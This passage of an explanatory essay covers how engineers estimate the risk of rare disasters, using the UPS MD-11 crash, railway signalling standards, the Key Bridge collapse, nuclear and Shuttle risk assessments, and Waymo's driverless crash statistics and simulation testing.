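On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo plane tore off during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The plane crashed just beyond the runway, killing its three pilots and 12 people on the ground. LEX18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15* reports that the NTSB was still investigating on the first anniversary, so its conclusions may change.

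The engine hung from a pylon. At the rear of the pylon, two metal lugs held a bearing, which had a steel outer ring called a race. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) describes ten earlier failures of this bearing, starting in 2002. In the first case, the race had broken in half and one lug had bent. In September 2007, mechanics found a broken race and a cracked lug on an aircraft that had made only 6,058 flights.

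Boeing, which had taken over the aircraft's designer, told the FAA that the 2007 failure was "not a safety issue". Its analysis showed almost no crack growth, and it believed that if one lug failed, the other would hold. But both lugs broke in the crash. They were not independent backups, because a broken race could damage both.

Boeing redesigned the bearing and recommended the new version to airlines in a 2008 service letter, a notice usually meant for routine information. Neither the letter nor a 2011 update mentioned the cracked lug. An FAA adviser testified that the crack had also been left out of the information in the formal safety process, and that the agency might otherwise have judged the risk differently. A former investigator told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that McDonnell Douglas, the original designer, had already called failures of the race a "safety of flight condition"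 in a 1980 bulletin.

The run of harmless failures could not confirm Boeing's analysis. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, ten failures without the loss of an engine show only that the chance of a broken race causing such a loss is at most 26 percent. The Associated Press' *A part that broke on a UPS plane that crashed in Kentucky* (2026) reports that Boeing had documented four failures by 2011, and with only those four, the upper bound is 53 percent.

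The count was also incomplete. Airlines and mechanics reported seven of the ten failures to Boeing and four to the FAA. Two went to both and one to neither. After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 remaining MD-11s and found broken races on three. Finding three in one search suggests that most earlier failures had gone unnoticed.

Meanwhile, the official response had become less cautious. In 2014, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to raise the threshold for the lugs' first advanced inspection from 19,900 flights to 29,260. The crashed aircraft was about 7,000 flights from its next detailed inspection, so it had probably passed the original threshold. UPS never required the closer bearing checks that Boeing recommended. The airline told the NTSB it had not done so because Boeing had wrongly said a bearing failure would not endanger the flight (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection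 of part that failed before engine flew*).

### When a count becomes a forecast

A precursor count supports a forecast only if the precursor can lead to the disaster being forecast. The broken races and the close encounters in Washington met this condition, but tool injuries at a refinery do not lead to explosions. The analyst also needs a defensible estimate of how often the precursor ends in disaster. Boeing based its estimate on a belief about the second lug, just as the FAA based its analysis after the first 737 MAX crash on a belief about pilots.

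Near misses are also a reliable guide to future accidents only if conditions stay stable. On the night of the Washington collision, one controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, which made it harder to notice a conflict. An average near-miss rate from quieter shifts would have understated the risk. Changes in reporting can also make the count misleading. If an airline persuades its pilots to report twice as many of their close calls, the count doubles even though the risk stays the same, or falls because the airline learns from the extra reports.

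Ocean airspace comes closest to meeting these conditions, because controllers can monitor large navigation errors and the geometry is simple. Where the conditions do not hold, an analyst can start from a target risk and work out how rarely precursors would have to end in an accident. To keep the Washington risk below 5 in a billion per takeoff or landing, encounters like the 85 closest could end in a collision no more than once in 18,000 times. Nobody had evidence for a rate that low, and a simple geometric estimate was 1 in 230.

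This approach can also help an organization decide which warnings to investigate first. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year, according to Aviation Week, and only 50 to 100 lead to a mandatory order. Engineers can give priority to reports where safety depends on one untested assumption. For the MD-11, that assumption was that the second lug would hold, and the cracked lug found in 2007 was a reason to test it.

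## How do railways, bridges, spaceflight and nuclear power estimate rare disasters?

Engineers in all four fields estimate rare disasters much as aviation engineers do, by combining the rates of events that are easier to count. Reactors and spacecraft have had enough accidents for a rough check, and the actual risk has often been three to ten times the calculated risk. Railways have set at least one limit that no test could confirm, and many American bridge owners never did the calculation.

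### Railways: tolerable hazards and integrity levels

Railway engineers start with a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate at which a railway will accept a particular dangerous state, such as a green signal leading to an occupied track. A hypothetical network has 200 signalling installations, and its managers will accept one collision from a false green signal every 1,000 years.

1. In 1,000 years, the 200 installations run for about 1.75 billion hours.
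2. If one false green signal in ten causes a collision, the managers can accept ten false signals in that time.
3. Each installation may therefore show one false green signal in 175 million hours, or about 5.7 per billion hours.

This rate determines the equipment's safety integrity level (SIL), which sets how strictly developers must design and check it. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels. The European standard for railway signalling equipment, which the standards body CENELEC reissued as *EN 50129:2026* (2026), uses the same four. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the limits in IEC 61508, along with the failure-free record that would support each level at 95 percent confidence.

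| Level | Dangerous failures, equipment in constant use | Failure-free hours needed | Chance of failure per demand, equipment used rarely | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 hours | 3 million | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million hours | 30 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million hours | 300 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
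| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million hours | 3 billion | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 |

The signals in the example need SIL 4. The required hours come from applying the rule of three to the stricter end of each band. Even the looser end of SIL 4 would require 300 million hours, which would take the 200 installations 171 years to accumulate.

Aviation practice does not assign software a failure rate, but IEC 61508 lists statistical testing as "highly recommended" for software at SIL 4, while noting that very low rates are hard to demonstrate. Daniels and Tudor object with the example of a program that counts its own runs and fails when the counter overflows, after 65,535 successful runs in a row. That is more than twice the number of successful runs the standard's table requires for SIL 3 equipment used on demand, although the standard also sets conditions for using the table.

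In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) estimates that the best testing finds only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours. Even the least strict SIL 4 target requires a failure rate a thousand times lower. The best developers he knew of left about one fault in 25,000 lines of code, so a program of 100,000 lines would have about four. He advises companies to stop claiming ultra-low failure rates. His argument is weaker for faults that cannot cause harm, and railways can make many faults harmless by stopping the train.

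### One failure in a trillion hours

Littlewood and Strigini mention a much stricter requirement, that a safety-critical processor on urban trains have a probability of failure below one in a trillion per hour. Confirming this by testing would take 3 trillion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years with a thousand processors running day and night.

The requirement had some justification. Over 30 years, a thousand such processors would run for a total of 263 million hours. The chance of at least one failure in that time would be 23 percent at a rate of one failure per billion hours, and about 1 in 3,800 at one per trillion.

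Engineers can calculate very small probabilities for some kinds of error without long tests. The railway magazine Le Rail (2021) describes two protections for software that keeps trains at least a braking distance apart. A "coded processor", developed in the 1980s, ensures that the computer runs the program as written. The B method, a form of mathematical proof, guards against mistakes in designing and writing the program.

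A coded processor attaches a check code to each value it handles. A code of 40 binary digits has about a trillion possible values, so a random error has roughly a 1 in a trillion chance of producing the right code. This estimate covers random errors in the computer, but not mistakes in the requirements, such as a wrong braking distance.

### Ships and bridges

On 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six road workers. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traced the first blackout to a loose signal wire, one of thousands on the ship. A badly placed label had kept the wire from fitting fully into its terminal.

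Nobody could have put a useful probability on that wire. The American formula for ship strikes doesn't need one, because it starts from how often ships go off course for any reason:

AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

- AF is the expected number of collapses a year.
- N is the number of ships that pass each year.
- PA is the chance that a ship goes off course.
- PG is the chance that an off-course ship hits a pier or span.
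- PC is the chance that the collision brings down the bridge.
- PF adjusts for anything that shields the piers, such as an island.

Engineers calculate AF for each pier and each class of ship, then add the results. The association of American state highway officials, AASHTO, published the method in 1991. The method sets the maximum acceptable yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 for bridges that are important links in the defence road network and 1 in 1,000 for others.

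The NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) applied the formula to the Key Bridge, where ships made 3,775 passages in 2023. It estimated 0.002921 collapses a year, or about 1 in 342, which is almost 30 times the limit for an important bridge. This equals one collapse per 1.3 million passages. The two piers beside the channel accounted for 98 percent of the risk. To illustrate the calculation with invented values, if 1 ship in 10,000 went off course, 1 in 50 of those hit an unshielded pier, and 4 in 10 of the collisions destroyed the bridge, the yearly risk would be about 0.003.

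The bridge's owner would have had to cut the risk by 97 percent to meet the limit. Larger barriers around the piers would lower PF, and compulsory tugs could help keep a disabled ship away.

At a yearly risk of 1 in 342, the bridge had an 87 percent chance of lasting the 47 years it stood. By the rule of three, 47 years without a collapse shows only that the yearly risk is below about 1 in 16. Ships had also grown. The container ship Blue Nagoya lost steering and hit the same pier as the Dali in 1977 or 1980 (the NTSB's reports differ). It weighed about a tenth as much as the Dali, and the fender stopped it with little damage to the pier. The Dali hit with more than four times the force the pier could withstand.

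One collapse cannot confirm the figure of 1 in 342. The NTSB calculated it after the accident, but the bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had reason to do so earlier. According to the NTSB, a representative of the authority told a harbour safety committee in 2006 that the bridge was not designed to withstand a collision with a large ship. AASHTO recommended but did not require the calculation for bridges built before 1991, and the authority never carried it out. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told WTOP (2025), a Washington radio station, that the authority could not supply the necessary data.

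The NTSB identified 68 other bridges without an up-to-date assessment. By November 2025, 13 owners had finished the calculation, and five of them had at least one bridge over the limit. Both spans of the Bay Bridge, Maryland's other large crossing, exceeded the limit.

### Nuclear power: adding up accident sequences

A probabilistic risk assessment calculates accident frequency for a whole plant or vehicle. At a nuclear plant, engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail, and they use fault trees to estimate the chance of each failure. They add up the frequencies of the sequences that end with badly overheated fuel to get the core-damage frequency. They then estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

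A plant with only two accident sequences, and invented numbers, illustrates the method:

- The plant loses outside power once in 20 years. All its backup generators fail 1 time in 1,000, and the operators fail to restore power in time in 1 case in 10. This adds 5 accidents per million years.
- A large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100. This adds 10 per million years.

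The total is 15 accidents per million years, or 1 in 67,000 a year. Suppose the engineers overlooked a flood that cuts outside power and drowns the generators once in 10,000 years, and that outside power returns too late to prevent an accident in half of those floods. The flood adds 50 accidents per million years and raises the total to 1 in 15,000 a year. A tsunami caused this kind of common-cause failure at Fukushima in 2011. The original estimate was too low by a factor of more than four, although the arithmetic was correct for every cause the engineers had listed.

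The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first full modern assessment of this kind, put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares that prediction with the world's record, counting three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. If the study's rate had applied worldwide, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4 percent.

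The size of the gap depends on which accidents and years an analyst counts. The first three rows below come from Benjamin and colleagues. The last row counts each of the three Fukushima meltdowns separately.

| What to count | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | Compared with the 1975 prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times |
| Accidents up to Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times |
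| Accidents from known risks | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times |
| Melted reactor cores | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 times |

Benjamin and colleagues regard only Fukushima as a risk that analysts already knew about. The accident at Three Mile Island became a meltdown mainly because the control room had inadequate diagnostic equipment, a problem the 1975 study had not considered in its estimate for emergency cooling. Operators at Chernobyl took harmful actions, but risk analyses of the time covered only operators' failures to act. The 1975 study looks accurate if we count only known risks, but people living near a reactor also face unknown ones.

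The other counts also have weaknesses. The count that stops at Chernobyl ends just after an accident, which makes the rate look high, as happened with the 787's batteries. It also includes a Soviet-designed reactor even though the study was about American ones. Counting cores works for estimating how many reactors are lost, but one tsunami destroyed three of the cores, so those three are not independent evidence about how often accidents start.

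Chance adds further uncertainty. Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years are compatible with any steady rate from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year. With 400 reactors worldwide, those rates would mean an average of one accident every 60 years and one every four years, respectively.

### Spaceflight: from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 12

NASA made little use of probabilities when it designed the Space Shuttle. It had turned to engineering judgment after risk estimates for the Apollo moon programme came out alarmingly high. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, says, "Statistics don't count for anything." When the Shuttle first flew in 1981, NASA assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

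In January 1986, the Shuttle Challenger broke apart on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

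The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, or 1 in 68. The second was Columbia in 2003.

| Assumed chance of loss per flight | Chance of a loss in the first 25 flights | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 22% | 39% |

Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) recalculated the risk at each stage using what NASA had learned in 30 years. Benjamin and colleagues report that its estimate for the first flight was 1 in 12. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss would have been only 12 percent. At 95 percent confidence, those 24 successes ruled out only a risk above about 1 in 8, so they could not have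 revealed a risk of 1 in 12.

In an interview quoted on the space history site collectSPACE, the Shuttle programme manager, John Shannon, said there had been "no way to know at the time". That is reasonable for the exact figure, but the engineers' estimate was far closer to it than the managers', and Benjamin and colleagues list an early analysis that gave 1 in 35.

They also estimate what a detailed risk assessment would have found at the time, by removing from Hamlin's model what NASA learned from the two accidents. Just before the Challenger accident, the actual risk was about five times what such an assessment would have predicted. By the 87th flight, it was still about three times the predicted risk.

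Hamlin found that the risk fell in steps, with little change over the first 25 flights. Redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40 percent. It later rose by about 80 percent because more debris hit the Shuttle after NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank. Foam fatally damaged Columbia's wing, and changes after that accident cut the risk by about 35 percent. By the end of the program, the risk was almost ten times lower than on the first flight.

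Benjamin and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve to the Shuttle and several rockets, in which the risk halves after about 40 flights. For the early Shuttle, Hamlin's steps are more convincing, because flights reduce risk only if engineers fix the problems those flights reveal. Feynman noticed that NASA's criteria for approving a launch often became gradually less strict.

New rockets also tend to fail more often than predicted. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flights have removed many early faults. Benjamin and colleagues infer from flight records that total risk was initially about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and about three times for the American Atlas.

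The Delta rocket had almost no such gap. Thor, an older rocket, had failed on five of its ten launches in its first year. Delta's designers started from Thor and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. This supports Downer's view that making small changes to a familiar design is safer than creating a new one.

### Data, design and the chance to learn

The four industries differ in how much evidence they collect and how long it stays relevant.

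| Industry | Data | Stability of design | Chance to learn before a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway signalling | Many identical units in constant use, but too few hours to confirm SIL 4 | Equipment lasts for decades, but software can change faster | Good where a detected fault stops the train |
| Bridges | Ship traffic is easy to count, but collapses are rare | The bridge stays the same while ships grow | Good if owners study strikes on other bridges |
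| Nuclear power | Three core-melt accidents in 15,000 reactor-years | Plants run for decades, but designs differ | Moderate, because lesser failures test only part of the plant |
| Space Shuttle | Two losses in 135 flights | One basic design with repeated changes | Poor, because there were few flights and NASA tolerated warnings |

Of these industries, bridge owners can improve their data most easily. According to the NTSB, large ships struck 40 of 176 American bridges on ocean shipping routes between 2002 and 2023, so engineers don't have to wait for a collapse to check their estimates of how often ships hit piers. Owners must repeat the calculation as ships get larger, because engineers can learn little about strikes by large ships from strikes by small ones.

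Nuclear power's 15,000 reactor-years of operation amount to about 131 million hours, which the world's larger jets now fly in 20 months. This is one reason Downer doubts that reactors can match the proven reliability of jetliners.

Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a safety margin to calculated risks, based on how far past estimates fell short. Their factors of roughly three to ten provide the kind of evidence Bishop and colleagues wanted about errors in past safety claims, but they come mostly from systems with fairly high calculated risks. They could be far too small for aviation's much lower limits, as they would have been for the 787's battery cells, which vented more than a hundred times as often as Boeing predicted.

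## How many miles would show that a driverless car is safe?

At the American road death rate for 2025, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, and at least one person had died by then in a crash involving one of its cars. Those miles are enough to show that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, but too few to compare deaths.

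The best-known version of this calculation comes from RAND, an American research organization. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that showing how reliable driverless cars are in terms of deaths and injuries would take millions of miles, if not billions. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they started from 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance without a death is:

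3.00 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time.

The federal road safety agency's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (NHTSA, 2026) puts the death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles, which gives the figure of 272 million miles. The required distance increases as human drivers get safer. At the agency's estimated rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, it is 303 million miles.

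A fleet that passes has shown only that it is probably no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is better takes more miles if the improvement is small. The table gives the distance a fleet would have to drive to have at least an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is below 1.10.

| True death rate compared with human drivers | Miles needed |
|---|---|
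| 20 percent lower | 13 billion |
| 50 percent lower | 1.8 billion |
| 80 percent lower | 570 million |

### What Waymo's record shows about injuries

Injury crashes are common enough to count. Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA. It compares its crash rate per mile with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The counts below follow from Waymo's published totals. The intervals treat the human rate as exact and cover only chance variation.

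| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The count of three could rise, because Waymo uses police reports to classify serious injuries and sometimes has to publish before it obtains them. But even with ten such crashes, the reduction would be 83 percent.

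An independent study found a smaller but still large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by car insurers, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Operators must report even minor scrapes, so the researchers read the crash reports and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes, 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. There were 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

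*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles by Waymo's own researchers, divided crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In Waymo's latest figures, there were 15 injury crashes of this type, against 404 expected from human drivers. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 against 169 expected.

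A driverless car can prevent only some rear-end crashes by driving better, because the driver behind usually causes them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) studied several operators and found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind about eight times as often as driverless cars hit the vehicle in front.

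These results are about Waymo. Other American operators do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

### Why deaths remain an open question

At the 2025 national rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths on average. Waymo says this is too little driving to test for a difference in death rates, and it does not report deaths separately from serious injuries.

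The first fatal crash involving a driverless car happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light when a speeding SUV hit the line of stopped vehicles, causing a six-car pile-up that killed one person, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a summary by the law firm Reyes Law, refers to three fatal cases but does not assign fault.

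Crashes that a driverless car did not cause belong in the count, because the human rate also includes crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong. The next table shows what different counts would mean over 271.3 million miles.

| Deaths counted | Rate per 100 million miles | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.86 |

With one death, Waymo's rate could be a small fraction of the national rate or well above it. The comparison is also unfair to Waymo in one respect, because the national rate counts the San Francisco death once, while a count of vehicles involved in fatal crashes would include it six times, once for each car. A proper benchmark would count vehicles for both Waymo and the nation, and would cover the same kinds of road.

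If Waymo's true death rate is 80 percent below the national one, it would need the 570 million miles given in the first table, which its fleet could reach around the end of 2027. Quartz (2026) puts Waymo's total through March 2026 at just over 220 million miles, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the next three months.

Until then, the argument that Waymo's cars reduce deaths rests on their injury record. This argument is reasonable because drunk driving, speeding and phone use cause many fatal crashes, and Waymo's cars avoid all three. But estimating deaths from injuries assumes that fatal crashes are more severe versions of the crashes Waymo already avoids, just as extreme value theory assumes that crashes are more severe versions of near misses. A driverless car could also kill people through mistakes that human drivers rarely make.

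### How fair is the comparison?

The estimated reduction in crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury-crash rate is a fifth higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but its benchmark for human drivers is 3.4 times as high. Waymo therefore reports a larger reduction in San Francisco (90 percent) than in Phoenix (71 percent). IIHS found the reverse, with 35 percent fewer crashes in San Francisco and 76 percent fewer in Phoenix. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, but their disagreement is a reason not to rely on figures for single cities.

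Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for injury crashes that aren't reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32 percent of the total. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The human benchmark would have to be 5.6 times the true rate for the reduction to disappear, and none of the known problems is nearly that large.

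Another problem is that an empty car has no occupants to hurt. Jang found nobody inside the vehicle in 52 percent of driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28 percent of those involving driverless cars and 66 percent of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the driverless figure to 44 percent, which removes about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes have fallen as much as its injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the benefit.

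Human drivers also include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims across 25 million miles of Waymo's driverless travel. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90 percent fewer than recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. There is no equivalent comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

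The count also leaves out some harm. To match police data, Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. This rule excludes an October 2025 crash near the Golden Gate Bridge. A routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

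These figures are weak evidence about safety on other roads or in other weather. The current cities have little snow, and the published comparison covers only surface streets. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides human benchmarks for freeways, but Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to use them.

### Software updates and school buses

Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions, although an update can make a car safer or more dangerous. A version in use for three months at the fleet's recent pace would cover about 50 million miles. Human drivers would average about 11 serious crashes over that distance, so five or fewer would be good evidence that the version was safer than they are. But 50 million miles without a death would only show that the version's death rate was below about 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times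 the human rate.

An update can fail to fix a fault, as happened with Waymo's school-bus violations. American drivers must stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 times that Waymo cars drove past a stopped bus, once while a student was still in the road. Waymo updated its software in November 2025, but the district recorded at least five more violations afterwards, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo then issued a formal recall.

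A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

A driverless car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury statistics. These violations are precursors to accidents, but we can't tell from crash records how often one would injure a child. Unlike one driver's carelessness, a fault in shared software is present in every car that runs it.

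This common cause makes crashes cluster, so intervals calculated as if crashes were independent are too narrow. It also makes a good average less reassuring. Suppose an update introduced a fault that killed someone once in a million miles. The fleet drives nearly 4 million miles a week, so the fault would cause about four deaths in the first week, more than the three expected from human drivers over all the miles in Waymo's record. Waymo can withdraw an update quickly, but only after somebody notices the fault.

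### Faster testing in simulation

Engineers can test each new version in simulated traffic before it reaches the road. Ordinary simulation has the same problem as road testing, because nearly all of the simulated driving is uneventful. Importance sampling avoids this by making dangerous events more common in the simulator and then correcting the results for the change.

If x is one simulated encounter, p(x) is its probability in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the simulator. After n simulated encounters:

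estimated crash probability = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the encounters that ended in a crash

In an invented example, the car ahead brakes violently in 1 in 10,000 encounters. The car under test crashes in 1 in 100 of those encounters and in no others, so the true crash probability is 1 in a million per encounter.

1. Engineers set the simulator so that violent braking happens in half of all encounters.
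2. Each crash then has a weight of 1/10,000 ÷ 1/2, or 1/5,000.
3. In 10,000 encounters, violent braking happens about 5,000 times and causes about 50 crashes.
4. The estimate is 50 × 1/5,000 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in a million.

Ordinary simulation would need 50 million encounters to produce 50 crashes, so the method is 5,000 times faster here. Its accuracy depends on knowing how often violent braking happens. If the true frequency is 1 in 5,000 encounters, the estimate is half the correct value.

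Choosing which events to make common is harder in real traffic, where a crash can develop over many seconds and involve several vehicles. In "Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles" (*Nature*, 2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to choose the moments when a dangerous manoeuvre would reveal most about the car under test. In ordinary training, the few critical moments get lost among millions of uneventful ones, so the team removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then tested a real automated car on two tracks, with simulated traffic around it.

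According to the paper, the method is 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. That would cut RAND's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But the speed-up applies to measuring the crash rate in the traffic model, and it provides no extra evidence that the model matches real traffic.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and researchers later applied it to cars. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as how a pedestrian moves and which sensor readings are wrong. The program receives a reward for causing a crash and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance.

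Suppose one crash requires a pedestrian to step out (a 1 in 1,000 chance) and a sensor to miss them (1 in 100), while another requires three separate sensor errors, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The first sequence has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening and the second has a 1 in a billion chance, so the program should choose the first. Engineers then have a specific weakness to fix, but they can't calculate a crash rate from it because they don't know how many other sequences also end in a crash.

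### Hazards missing from the simulator

In the braking example, suppose a child also runs out from behind a parked van in 1 encounter in 100,000, and the car hits the child one time in ten. This adds another 1 in a million to the true crash probability, doubling it to 2 in a million. If the simulator doesn't include children running out from behind vans, running it longer narrows the margin of error, but the estimate stays at 1 in a million.

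Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This supports the claim that Waymo's cars would avoid many deaths that human drivers cause. But the test used only crashes that humans had already had, so it could not include new ones that driverless cars might cause.

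Newer simulators partly answer the objection, because familiar road users can interact in them in ways the builders did not expect. *TeraSim* (2025) describes one that generates continuous traffic. The paper reports that the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, crashed about once every 240 miles in it, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. But the test gave the program perfect information about its surroundings, so it could not reveal crashes caused by faulty sensing.

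Developers often test a driverless car by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the problem and driving on. In his 2018 paper "The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling", Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that this may never make a car safe enough if most surprises are of kinds that each occur extremely rarely.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 1 million |
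| How often each kind occurs | Once in a million miles | Once in 10 billion miles |
| All surprises, before any fixes | One in 10,000 miles | One in 10,000 miles |
| All surprises, after 10 million miles of finding and fixing | One in 220 million miles | One in 10,010 miles |

Car B's engineers fix about a thousand problems but barely make the car safer. Even after Waymo's 271 million miles, they would have removed less than 3 percent of the surprises. The process that made airliners safe works only if a design has few enough faults for engineers to find them in service.

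Waymo's recalls in 2026 involved the sort of events Koopman had in mind. One covered 3,791 cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Another followed at least 13 entries into closed freeway work zones, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). A third followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed a police officer directing traffic before something blocked its view of the officer.

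The crash record limits how pessimistic this argument can be. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes in 271 million miles, and that count includes any caused by surprises. However many kinds of surprise exist, we can say with 95 percent confidence that serious crashes happen no more than about once in 31 million miles on the streets where the cars have driven. A heavy tail could keep that rate from falling much further, and the rate could rise when the cars move to freeways or snowy cities, where they would meet surprises that the record does not include.

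Koopman's remedy is for a car to recognize that it is in an unfamiliar situation and do something safe. A car has an advantage over an airliner here because it can usually stop, although stopping caused the Waymo crash on US 101.

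## Can software that learns from data meet aviation's limits?

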